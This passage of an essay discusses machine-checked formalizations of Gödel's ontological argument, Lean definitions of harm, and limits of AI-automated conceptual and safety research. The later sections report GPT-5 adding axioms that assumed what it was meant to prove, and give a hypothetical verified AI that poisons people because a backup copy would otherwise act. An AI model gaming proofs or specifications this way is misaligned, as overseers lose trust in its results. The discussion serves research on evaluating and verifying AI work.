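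With either repair, the argument still needs a proof that a God-like being is possible. The automatic provers could not find one when the conjunction axiom covered only two properties at a time, and *Demodalising Gödel's God* (Benzmüller, 2026) shows that none exists. Its countermodel has one world, whose individuals are the natural numbers. For every number n, the property of being greater than n is positive. The conjunction of any two of these properties is also positive, and some numbers have both. But no number is greater than every n, so no individual has all the positive properties.

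In a footnote, Gödel extends his axiom that the conjunction of two positive properties is positive to "any number of summands". If infinite conjunctions are allowed, being God-like is a positive property, because it is the conjunction of all positive properties. Scott's version instead assumes that being God-like is positive.

The footnote is itself open to interpretation, since "any number" might include zero and one. In *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, Benzmüller (2026) uses the extended axiom, and the axiom that exactly one of a property and its negation is positive, to prove that a God-like being is possible. Being God-like is positive because it is the conjunction of all positive properties. The rest of the proof needs only the cases of zero and one from the extended axiom. A conjunction of no properties is true of everything, so the property that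 everything has must be positive. A conjunction of one property has the same instances as that property, so any property that necessarily has the same instances as being God-like is positive. If a God-like being were impossible, the impossible property would therefore be positive. Its negation, the property that everything has, would also be positive, which contradicts the second axiom.

Benzmüller remarks that letting the axiom cover empty conjunctions is arguably more than Gödel's footnote intends. The proof no longer works if the axiom excludes them. The formal wording covered a case that its author may never have considered, as did the definition of a congruent number that admitted 0.

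### Premises the proof does not need

In Scott's version, a positive property must be possible, because an impossible one would imply its own negation. Being God-like is positive, so there is a God-like being in some world accessible from ours. That being has necessary existence, and being God-like is one of its essences, so every world accessible from there also has a God-like being. If accessibility works in both directions, our world is accessible from there, so it has a God-like being too.

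Philosophers usually run the argument in a logic called S5, which assumes that accessibility between worlds runs both ways, that every world is accessible from itself, and that a world accessible in two steps is also accessible in one. The proof, checked in both Isabelle and Lean, uses only the first assumption. Nitpick finds a model in which the other two assumptions hold but the first does not, and the conclusion fails.

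A list of the premises a proof uses may include some that the theorem doesn't need. In Benzmüller's Lean version, the first proof of the contradiction relied on at least one individual existing, but only because a simplification tactic used that fact, and a shorter proof didn't need it.

Automatic provers have also removed premises from older arguments. Paul Oppenheimer and Edward Zalta ran the program Prover9 on their reconstruction of Anselm's 11th-century argument and found that one of its three premises was enough. Communications of the ACM called the result one of the more interesting discoveries in the field.

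Mühlenbeck and Benzmüller describe an even simpler version of Gödel's argument with only three axioms: being different from oneself is not positive, being God-like is positive, and any property that a positive property implies is positive. Suppose some world has no God-like being. At that world, being God-like vacuously implies being different from oneself, which would therefore be positive, contradicting the first axiom. So every world has a God-like being. The proof doesn't use the notions of essence or necessary existence.

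This version is far better than Gödel's by Carnap's standard of simplicity. But its shorter proof makes it easier to see that the axioms nearly assume the conclusion, and someone who doubted the conclusion would probably reject the axiom that being God-like is positive. Benzmüller therefore writes in *Symbolic AI and Gödel's Ontological Argument* that theologians and philosophers now need to investigate the simplified variants.

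Another experiment suggests that the axioms specify how "positive" properties relate to one another but leave the reader to supply the idea that they are good. Benzmüller and Scott restated the axioms for negative properties and derived the necessary existence of an "Evil-like" being. This being has exactly the same properties as the God-like being, because only the label has changed. Under Gödel's original axioms, by contrast, no being can have every non-positive property.

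### Modal collapse

The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel noticed that Gödel's axioms also imply that whatever is true is necessarily true, which philosophers call modal collapse. Suppose that a coin has landed heads. The God-like being then has the property of being such that the coin landed heads. Being God-like is an essence of that being, so it necessarily implies this property too. Every accessible world has a God-like being, so the coin landed heads in every one of them. The same reasoning applies to any other fact, so nothing could have been different.

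Isabelle confirms the derivation for Scott's version and for both repairs of Gödel's version. The earlier consistency check did not reveal it because Nitpick's model has only one world, where everything true is trivially necessary.

Odifreddi and Gomes recently argued in *Logica Universalis* that the collapse is inherent in any theory in which the positive properties form an ultrafilter and God is its principal generator. For every property, an ultrafilter contains either that property or its negation, but not both, and it is closed under conjunction and implication. God is its principal generator if the positive properties are exactly those God has.

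Benzmüller replies in *Demodalising Gödel's God* with a model that has two worlds and a single individual, who is God-like at both. The positive properties at each world are the ones this individual has there, so they form an ultrafilter generated by the individual. If the coin lands heads at only one world, being such that the coin landed heads is positive at that world but not at the other, and there is no modal collapse.

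This model violates Gödel's axiom that positive properties are necessarily positive. With that axiom, the collapse follows almost immediately, as these lines continuing the earlier Lean file show:

```
theorem collapse (P : (Entity → World → Prop) → World → Prop)
    (const : ∀ (q : World → Prop) w, P (fun _ => q) w ↔ q w)
    (rigid : ∀ p w v, R w v → P p w → P p v)
    (q : World → Prop) (w v : World) (hR : R w v) (hq : q w) : q v :=
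  (const q v).mp (rigid _ w v hR ((const q w).mpr hq))
```

`P` means "positive", and `fun _ => q` is the property of being such that `q`. The hypothesis `const` makes that property positive at exactly the worlds where `q` is true. This follows from the ultrafilter conditions, because nothing has the property where `q` is false, and a property without instances can't be positive. The hypothesis `rigid` is Gödel's axiom. Benzmüller proves that this axiom is equivalent to modal collapse if the positive properties form an ultrafilter at each world.

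He also concedes that Odifreddi and Gomes may have meant a single ultrafilter, the same at every world. On that reading, the axiom is part of the definition for properties of the kind Gödel had in mind, and their claim is correct. The formal work has therefore narrowed the dispute to what "the ultrafilter of positive properties" means, and neither side can settle that with another proof.

### Revisions and replies

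Critics of Gödel's argument object that modal collapse rules out free will. Several philosophers have revised his definitions to avoid the collapse, and each revision blocks a different step of the derivation.

C. Anthony Anderson allowed some properties to be neither positive nor negative. He also redefined a God-like being as one whose necessary properties are exactly the positive ones. Such a being can also have properties that are neither necessary to it nor positive, like being such that the coin landed heads.

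Melvin Fitting applied "positive" to sets of individuals instead of concepts. A concept such as being the tallest person in the room can pick out different people at different worlds, whereas a set always has the same members. At a world where a coin landed heads, everyone has the property of being such that the coin landed heads, so the set of individuals with that property contains everyone. A God-like being at another world may belong to that same set even if the coin landed tails there.

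Srećko Kovač instead restricted what counts as a property. In his logic, "being such that the coin landed heads" is not a property, because the condition isn't about the individual that is supposed to satisfy it.

In *Computer-supported Analysis of Positive Properties, Ultrafilters and Modal Collapse*, Benzmüller and Fuenmayor (2019) used Isabelle to compare Scott's version of Gödel's ontological argument with Anderson's and Fitting's revisions. Both revisions still imply that a God-like being necessarily exists, but not that every truth is necessary (modal collapse). The revisions therefore succeed as logic, but whether to adopt them depends on what the definitions were for.

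Mühlenbeck and Benzmüller think Gödel wanted the collapse. They cite a note in which he wrote that the necessity of whatever is true "should follow first from the existence of God". They also object that the revisions allow models with fewer positive properties, in which God is no longer the greatest conceivable being. They answer the worry about free will by arguing that determinism excludes freedom only in a limited world, and that Gödel's world is absolutely infinite and contains every possibility.

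The note is good evidence about Gödel's intention. If the aim is to capture his concept, the collapse may even count in favour of the definitions. The reply about free will is much weaker. It depends on the idea of an absolutely infinite world, which nobody has formalized, as Mühlenbeck and Benzmüller acknowledge. It is also not obvious why a choice would be free just because the world has no limits. Someone who thinks that God could have created a different world, or none, has good reason to reject these definitions even if Gödel would have accepted them.

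The objection about God's greatness depends on how one measures greatness. In *Demodalising Gödel's God*, Benzmüller notes that God still generates the relevant ultrafilter in Anderson's and Fitting's versions, so by that measure God is no less great. But he adds that a revision could keep this feature while narrowing the range of properties that count as positive, and that the formal notion does not settle what Anselm meant by greatness.

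### Which conditions define a property

Kovač's restriction on properties is similar to one that keeps Zalta's theory of abstract objects consistent. In Zalta's theory, abstract objects can encode properties without having them in the ordinary way, which he calls exemplifying them. Sherlock Holmes, for example, encodes being a detective but does not exemplify it. For any condition on properties, there is an abstract object that encodes exactly the properties that satisfy it.

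Let K be the property of encoding some property that one does not exemplify, and take the abstract object that encodes only K. If it exemplifies K, then it exemplifies the only property it encodes, so it does not meet the condition for K. If it does not exemplify K, then it encodes a property that it does not exemplify, so it does meet the condition. Either way there is a contradiction. The theory avoids this known paradox by forbidding the use of conditions about encoding to define properties.

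Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta (2017) report in *Mechanizing Principia Logico-Metaphysica in Functional Type Theory* that early experiments in Isabelle brought back a well-known paradox. The theory's rule for forming properties was consistent by itself, but became inconsistent when they simply combined it with the theory's logic of complex terms. These terms include descriptions such as "the object that ...", which can contain a forbidden condition, a possibility that readers had overlooked.

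This theory is also hard to translate faithfully into Isabelle, because any condition on x defines a function of x in Isabelle's logic. If a translator counted every such function as one of Zalta's properties, K would be one of them, and the translation would be inconsistent even if the original theory were not. The translator therefore has to decide which functions represent properties before proving anything.

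### Choosing a logic for ethics

Ethical theories require a similar decision about the word "ought". In the simplest logic of obligation, something ought to be the case exactly when it is true at every ideal world. Suppose you ought to keep a promise, so that you keep it at every ideal world. If "if you break the promise, you ought to apologise" is translated as "at every ideal world, if you break the promise, you apologise", the translation is vacuously true. Translating "if you break the promise, you ought to boast about it" in the same way also gives a vacuously true sentence.

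Dyadic deontic logic treats "A ought to be the case, given B" as a basic relation between two propositions. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) formalizes Immanuel Kant's theory in Isabelle using this logic. Kant's central test is whether everyone could act on the principle, or maxim, behind an action. Anyone formalizing the test has to decide how to describe the maxim, because "I will lie to get a loan" and "I will lie to save a friend from a murderer" may receive different verdicts even though both involve lying.

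The project also produced a set of tests for how well such a system agrees with the philosophical literature, and the new system did better on them than two earlier formalizations of Kant. The tests work like the positive and negative cases for a mathematical definition, except that Kant scholars disagree about some of the right answers. Good results show agreement with the readings the tests assume. The developer of the new system also designed the tests, so a set written by other Kant scholars would be more convincing.

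Alan Gewirth's Principle of Generic Consistency is a revised form of the golden rule. Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must claim a right to freedom and well-being, and must therefore grant the same right to everyone else who acts. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) describes a formalization in an extended version of José Carmo and Andrew Jones's dyadic logic. The proof follows the steps of Gewirth's argument, and automatic provers helped to reveal and fix some minor problems in it, which *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) calls "hidden issues".

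Even with those gaps repaired, a critic can grant every step and still reject the principle by denying that wanting freedom commits a person to claiming a right to it. Before that objection can be expressed in Isabelle, someone has to write "claims a right" as a formula, and an unsympathetic translator might choose one from which the conclusion doesn't follow.

### A language model translates the definitions into Lean

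Theorem provers such as Leo-II search for proofs by fixed rules and do not take philosophical prose as input. More recently, Benzmüller used a language model, Anthropic's Claude, to translate the formalization of Gödel's argument from Isabelle to Lean. The Isabelle version consists of 30 files, covering Gödel's axioms, both repairs, Scott's version and many variations on them. Claude worked interactively with Benzmüller and wrote the Lean statements and proofs.

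Benzmüller used a separate program, rather than Claude's report, to check whether the translation was accurate. The program parsed the Isabelle and Lean versions of 548 statements, and every pair matched apart from variable names. He confirmed that it detected deliberate changes to the Lean files, such as a moved bracket or two swapped variables. Lean's kernel checked the proofs.

For one repair of Gödel's argument, the archived Isabelle files included as an axiom the claim that a God-like being is possible, and some later results depended on it. Automatic provers had reported proofs of the claim, but Isabelle's own tools could not reconstruct them. The Lean port includes a short proof.

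The same statement can mean different things in Isabelle and Lean, because every type in Isabelle has at least one member, whereas a type in Lean may be empty. If there were no possible worlds, any claim about all worlds would be vacuously true, and Gödel's inconsistent axioms would become consistent. Benzmüller therefore had to add the assumption in Lean that at least one world exists, which Isabelle had supplied automatically.

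This project is strong evidence that a language model can help move existing definitions between proof assistants, but it doesn't show how well one can write definitions from philosophical prose, because Claude had the Isabelle files to follow. Gödel's manuscript would be a good test of that. If a model added the missing condition to his definition of essence without mentioning it, the axioms would be consistent, but the reader would not learn that the original was inconsistent. Scott made the same correction without comment in 1970, and nobody discovered until 43 years later that it had removed an inconsistency.

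## What formal checking can tell us about AI conceptual work

An AI system can propose a definition of harm in Lean and prove theorems about it, just as it can for congruent numbers. But no library contains an accepted definition of harm to compare it with, and philosophers disagree about what a good one should imply. Once Lean accepts the definition, how much we should trust it depends on who chose the theorems and why.

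### A poisoning that harms nobody

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) start from the counterfactual comparative account, which they call the most widely accepted definition of harm. On this account, an act harms a person if that person would have been better off without it.

Suppose that A poisons someone, and the victim's welfare falls from 10 to 0. B was waiting with the same poison and would have used it if A had not. Here is the case in Lean, where `!` means "not" and `||` means "or":

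```
def bPoisons (aPoisons : Bool) : Bool := !aPoisons

def welfare (a b : Bool) : ℕ := if a || b then 0 else 10

def Harm (actual alternative : ℕ) : Prop := actual < alternative

theorem A_did_no_harm :
    ¬ Harm (welfare true (bPoisons true))
           (welfare false (bPoisons false)) :=
  Nat.lt_irrefl 0
```

The victim's welfare is 0 after A's act, and would also have been 0 if A had not acted, because B would have acted instead. The proof that A did no harm is that 0 is not less than 0. B did no harm either, because B did nothing. So by this definition nobody harmed the victim, even though the victim was poisoned.

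Nearly everyone would reject that verdict, but Lean gives no warning because the theorem is true of `Harm` as defined. A person has to spot the problem using their own judgement about harm.

The formal check is still useful because a defender of the definition can't reply that the critic made a mistake in reasoning. They have to give up the definition, accept that A did no harm, or argue that the code misdescribes the case. For example, they might say that A struck an hour before B would have, so the victim lost an hour of life. That would make A's act a harm, but a tiny one, which is hardly what people mean when they accuse a poisoner of harming someone.

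The same definition does well elsewhere. Richens and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. A second cures 80% and kills the rest. Under either treatment 80% survive, yet doctors prefer the first, which never kills anyone. The definition explains this preference by counting as harmed the 10% of patients who die from the second treatment but would have survived without it.

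That treatment actually kills 20% of patients, but the definition ignores half of these deaths because the disease would have killed those patients anyway. It counts no harm from A for the same reason. Richens and colleagues offer a more complicated measure for cases like this. Someone who had checked only that the simple definition ranks the treatments correctly would have had no reason to look for another measure.

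### Repairs that add a new choice

The philosopher Ben Bradley called harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and suggested replacing it with better-behaved notions. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) quote Bradley but think causal models can rescue the concept. A causal model represents the relevant facts as variables, with equations for how they depend on one another.

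To decide whether A's act caused the victim's low welfare, their method lets us change the act while holding other facts as they actually were. B did not in fact use the poison, so we can hold that fixed:

```
theorem A_did_harm :
    Harm (welfare true (bPoisons true))
         (welfare false (bPoisons true)) :=
  Nat.zero_lt_succ 9
```

The comparison is now between 0 and 10, so A did harm the victim.

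This repair doesn't handle another example that Beckers and colleagues discuss. Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, and Batman's decision caused him not to have them, but it sounds wrong to say that Batman harmed him. Beckers and colleagues therefore add a default utility, a baseline level of welfare, and count an outcome as harm only if it falls below that baseline. Robin had no reason to expect the clubs, so his baseline is his welfare without them.

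The table applies each version of the definition to the poisoning, the golf clubs, and a customer who decides not to tip a waiter.

| Case | Worse off than without the act | Holding other facts fixed | Also below the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning, nobody else waiting | Harm | Harm | Harm |
| Poisoning, B waiting | No harm | Harm | Harm |
| Keeping the golf clubs | Harm | Harm | No harm |
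| Not tipping in the United States | Harm | Harm | Harm |
| Not tipping where nobody expects a tip | Harm | Harm | No harm |

The verdicts in the last column are all sensible, but they depend on the choice of default. Beckers and colleagues point out that the golf clubs and the tip have the same causal structure and can have the same utilities. No definition that uses only causes and welfare can distinguish the two cases, so the distinction has to come from the default. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default and regard this flexibility as an advantage. If two people disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending the patient's life, the definition can represent their dispute as one about the right default.

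The flexibility also makes the definition hard to refute. Beckers and colleagues complain that the more complicated measure in *Counterfactual harm* lets a modeller tailor the results by choosing which causal paths to count. The default is open to the same complaint, because an author who knows that the answer should be "no harm" can lower the default until the definition gives that answer. The last column is therefore only weak evidence for the definition unless somebody fixed the defaults before working out the verdicts.

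### What mathematics has that conceptual work lacks

Readers could trust Lean's statement of the Riemann hypothesis because mathematicians already agreed on what it meant, other people had written the definitions before the proof existed, and statements known to be equivalent provided a further check. In other projects, later theorems have exposed bad definitions. An AI-written definition of harm currently has almost none of this support, though people could supply some of it.

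Writing a definition can't by itself create agreement on the concept, but people already agree about many cases. They could collect those cases, along with disputed ones labeled as such, and check definitions against them. This would at least catch definitions that misclassify the easy cases.

A shared library would be easier to build. Beckers and colleagues took their account of causation from Halpern's earlier work and found that it resolved several puzzles in the literature on harm without adjustment. Nobody designed the account to give the right answers about harm, so this result is reassuring in the same way as a theorem stated with definitions already in Mathlib. Philosophers disagree about causation, welfare and obligation, so the library would need several versions of each. An author could then show which conclusions hold under every version.

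Independent equivalents are much harder to find. Rival definitions of harm usually disagree in some cases. Suppose a doctor prescribes the recommended medicine and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. Richens and colleagues define harm by comparing an act with a default action. The obvious default is to follow the guidelines, which the doctor did, so Beckers and colleagues object that there is no harm under this definition. Their own definition can count the reaction as harm because its baseline is a level of welfare, not an action. A proof in Lean could still show that two definitions agree under certain conditions, and a reviewer could then concentrate on cases where those conditions don't hold.

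Using a definition reveals less about whether it is right in conceptual work than in mathematics. A mathematical definition is wrong if it prevents the proof of a theorem that mathematicians know to be true, but if a definition of harm leads to an unwelcome legal rule, its defenders can say that the rule is right. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes a similar difference between sciences. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible "aether", but experiments eventually corrected them. This kind of correction works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test.

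### What formalization adds to a dispute

Supporters of formalization can point to how much it clarifies disagreements. In another of Beckers and colleagues' examples, an autonomous car will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds, but its rules give the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into a safety fence without alerting him, and he is injured. The manufacturer points out that doing nothing would have injured him more seriously. Bob replies that he could have avoided any injury if the car had alerted him.

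In the manufacturer's causal model, the car can either do nothing or hit the fence. Bob's model adds a third option, alerting him. If the default is that Bob is uninjured, both models imply that the car harmed him, but only the manufacturer's supports the excuse that the alternative was worse. A reviewer can therefore check whether alerting Bob was a real option and whether he is as good a driver as he thinks, instead of studying the whole argument. Beckers and colleagues claim only to have shown where the two sides disagree.

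A sceptic can answer that the remaining question was always the difficult one. How true this is depends on the case, because replacing one question with another is progress only if people have better ways to settle the new question. Whether a waiter can reasonably expect a tip is easier to investigate than what harm is, because we can find out what customers usually do. For the patient in great pain, choosing the default seems just as hard as the original question.

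Exact code may also make a definition look more trustworthy than it is. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) gave 303 logic problems written in English to two 2025 models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The models had to invent their own predicates, as an AI system would for most philosophical concepts. When they wrote the translation and proof together, 87% to 99% of the results compiled. The researchers found no sign that the models systematically distorted translations to get a proof, but some errors went undetected. In a problem about a design *by* Max, DeepSeek-R1 used a predicate for designs that Max *adores*, and the judge model missed it.

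When nearly all definitions compile, compiling is almost no evidence of faithfulness. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader gives a definition a 50% chance of being faithful, and that 99% of faithful definitions and 95% of unfaithful ones would compile. If the definition compiles, the reader's estimate should rise only to 51%. If it instead passes a test that 95% of faithful definitions but only 40% of unfaithful ones would pass, the estimate should rise to about 70%. Proving many theorems about a definition isn't evidence of faithfulness either, if an unfaithful definition would have had just as many.

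It is plausible that people examine a definition less carefully once it is in Lean, but nobody seems to have measured this. Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to expect even careful readers to miss mistakes. Developers train AI systems on human approval, which removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. In a definition, the remaining mistakes would tend to be in cases that nobody thought to try.

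### Carlsmith on automating conceptual research

Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) is about using AI systems to work out how to make more advanced AI safe. Carlsmith classifies research by how people can evaluate it. For some research, they can check whether a number improved. In sciences such as physics and biology, they rely on experiments and mathematics. In what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy and long-range forecasting, they can only think and argue. Einstein's theory of relativity doesn't count as conceptual in this sense, because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

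Anthropic's AI agents looked for ways to make a model less deceptive, and their best method scored higher on safety benchmarks than experienced researchers' ideas did. People can score that kind of research, but they have no such benchmark for a definition of harm.

A formal definition falls partly into two of Carlsmith's categories. People were already good at evaluating the theorems about it as mathematics, and Lean helps with that part. But Carlsmith lists formalizing concepts such as agency as conceptual research, and thinks humanity has a fairly weak record of evaluating such work.

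Carlsmith is nevertheless fairly optimistic. An AI system would only have to match the best human experts, and analytic philosophers often agree about what counts as a forceful objection even when they disagree about the answer. For example, people who hold very different views of harm can all see that the waiting poisoner case is a problem for the simple definition.

Carlsmith also suggests evaluating both the work and the system that produced it. Researchers could study how well a system's performance on tasks they can check predicts its performance on harder ones. Recreating hidden Mathlib definitions would be one checkable task, but success on concepts with settled boundaries might not carry over to concepts without them.

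Carlsmith also proposes a more direct experiment, in which researchers would plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether help from AI makes those people better at spotting them. The same experiment with definitions of harm would give an error rate for reviewers, which nobody has yet. But it could cover only mistakes that the researchers had thought of, and Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to make some that people wouldn't. They imagine an agent that names a test file `scheming_test.py`, which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

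Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues mostly about how much checkable work can help with work that can't be checked. Carlsmith thinks AI systems could run a huge number of experiments on evaluation methods, which would make conceptual work easier to automate. Bowkis and colleagues see the same methods as the leading candidates but stress that each has unsolved problems. They also warn that a mistaken safety assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

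### The specification problem in provably safe AI

Some researchers want to prove that an AI system is safe, so the definition of harm has practical consequences. Tegmark (2023), in *Provably Safe AI*, argues for making harm impossible according to the laws of physics. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes less absolute proposals, each with three parts. A world model predicts the effects of the system's actions, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model or gives an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

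The paper ranks specifications from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. An AI-written definition of harm that people had audited piece by piece would be at level 5. The paper calls "harm" a vague predicate with controversial edge cases. Forbidding a chatbot to give advice it believes is harmful would remove the need to predict every consequence, but someone would need a reliable way to find out what the chatbot believes.

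Replacing harm with something easier to measure also runs into Goodhart's law. A measure that usually tracks harm can stop doing so once a capable system optimizes for it. For example, suppose a verifier proves that an AI system never harms anyone under the simple counterfactual definition. If a second copy of the system is always ready to do whatever the first refrains from doing, the first can poison people without violating its specification. The proof would still be valid, but the backup would make almost any act permissible.

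A more accurate world model would not fix this. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* explains how to allow for errors in the model. If the chance of an error is at most ε at each of n steps, a system proved to meet its specification will meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an ε of 0.1% and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37%. But the bound only covers whether the system meets its specification, and the two copies could meet their specifications with certainty and still have this problem.

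In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the three-part approach has not solved the problem because "you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model matches the world, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time studying specific threats directly. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* recommends extreme scepticism about strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* treats these as the two most substantive critiques. A commenter on that reply asked how anyone would write a specification that stops an AI system from exploiting human psychology.

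*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* responds to such worries by pointing out that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what a system should do, and that a world model at least makes its assumptions explicit. It also recommends starting with tasks that have simpler specifications, such as a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or a DNA synthesizer that cannot make certain pathogens. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the reply likewise thought much of the plan unrealistic but saw real promise in using AI to secure software.

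I find the reply about simpler tasks more convincing than the one about other approaches. A synthesizer can compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, and a proof that it always does so would be valuable. But the proof wouldn't show whether the people who wrote the list correctly judged which sequences are dangerous. Other approaches also need a definition of harm, but that doesn't make the definition any easier to write.

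The paper's most useful suggestion for reviewers is to have AI systems look for cases where two proposed specifications give different verdicts. The waiting poisoner is such a case for the first two versions of the definition in the table. Lean can certify that the verdicts differ, and a person only has to decide which one is right.

### Fixing the consequences in advance

Reviewers can also decide what a definition must imply before anyone writes it. Convention T was a requirement of this kind, although Tarski wrote both the requirement and the definition. For a concept such as harm, the procedure might work like this:

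1. A panel describes a range of cases and gives its verdict on each, marking any on which its members disagree.
2. Other people translate the cases into Lean and fix any defaults, without seeing a proposed definition.
3. An AI system sees some of the cases and writes a definition.
4. Lean checks proofs of whether the definition gives the panel's verdict, including for the cases that the system did not see.
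5. The panel examines each mismatch. It either rejects the definition or changes its own verdict and publishes its reasons.

Lean can be useful before there is a definition to test. If the formal descriptions of the golf clubs and the tip are identical, no definition can give the panel a different verdict for each:

```
theorem cannot_separate {Case : Type} (clubs tip : Case)
    (same : clubs = tip) (harm : Case → Prop) :
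    ¬ (¬ harm clubs ∧ harm tip) :=
  fun h => h.1 (same ▸ h.2)
```

The panel would then know it had to either add something to the descriptions, such as what each person could reasonably expect, or change one of its verdicts.

Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure on a philosophical concept, but there is evidence for parts of it. In ReuseBench, a judge model predicted much better which mathematical definitions would cause trouble when it also saw basic properties from the textbook. The properties mainly prevented false alarms. Pan and colleagues report that with the definitions alone, the judge rejected 21 of the 30 bad sets of definitions but also 18 of the 50 good ones. With the properties, it rejected 22 of the bad sets and, judging by its overall accuracy, only a handful of good ones. It still missed about a quarter of the bad sets, and the experiment measured how usable the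 definitions were, not how faithful they were.

The literature on harm provides a less formal test. Philosophers had published the waiting-threat and golf-club cases before Beckers and colleagues wrote their definition, so other people had chosen the test cases. But Beckers and colleagues knew the expected verdicts and could choose a default for each case. The allergic reaction was a better test of the definition in *Counterfactual harm*, because its critics published the example after the definition and had no reason to make it easy. But it is only one case, and its force depends on accepting the critics' choice of default action.

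Separating the tasks doesn't guarantee honest results. In another part of their experiment, Kim and colleagues had each model write the translation first, then prove the conclusion in a separate step without changing the translation. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs, and in more than half of these it assumed what it was meant to prove. Comparing the two steps exposed the added axioms. DeepSeek-R1 almost never added axioms, but it made mistakes in the original translation, which the comparison couldn't reveal. In both conditions the same model did all the work, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with different people in each role. It does suggest that software should enforce the separation and that someone needs to check the translated cases as carefully as the definition.

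The way a case is translated into a formal model can determine its verdict. In one of Bradley's examples, Batman dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball would have killed him. If the causal model records only the heart attack, the cannonball and the death, the heart attack does not count as a cause of the death under Beckers and colleagues' method. If the model also records whether the heart attack or the cannonball killed him, the heart attack does count. Both models seem like reasonable translations of the story. So even if a panel agreed on the verdict for every case in English, the formal result could still depend on how someone translated the cases into Lean.

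The procedure also can't detect a mistake that everyone shares. If nobody on the panel thinks of a second poisoner, the simple definition will pass. Adding more cases helps only if they are different enough. A definition could also always pass by listing the known cases, which is a good reason to keep some cases hidden from the AI system and to replace them after use. Panels with different philosophical views, each with its own list, would probably find more mistakes than one large panel that had to compromise.

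Panels may also differ in what they require of a definition. A panel that believed some events could have turned out otherwise would have rejected Gödel's axioms because they lead to modal collapse, while Gödel himself may have welcomed that result. The procedure can show which definitions satisfy which panel, but not which panel to use.

Finally, a good definition sometimes shows that an earlier verdict was wrong, as in Carnap's example of whales and fish. Never letting the panel change its verdicts would block such improvements, but if the panel changes them whenever a definition conflicts with them, the list can't rule out any definition. A sensible compromise is to allow a change only if the panel can defend the new verdict without mentioning the definition. Zoologists could do that for whales by pointing to their lungs and milk. A similar defence of the verdict that A did no harm is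 hard to imagine.
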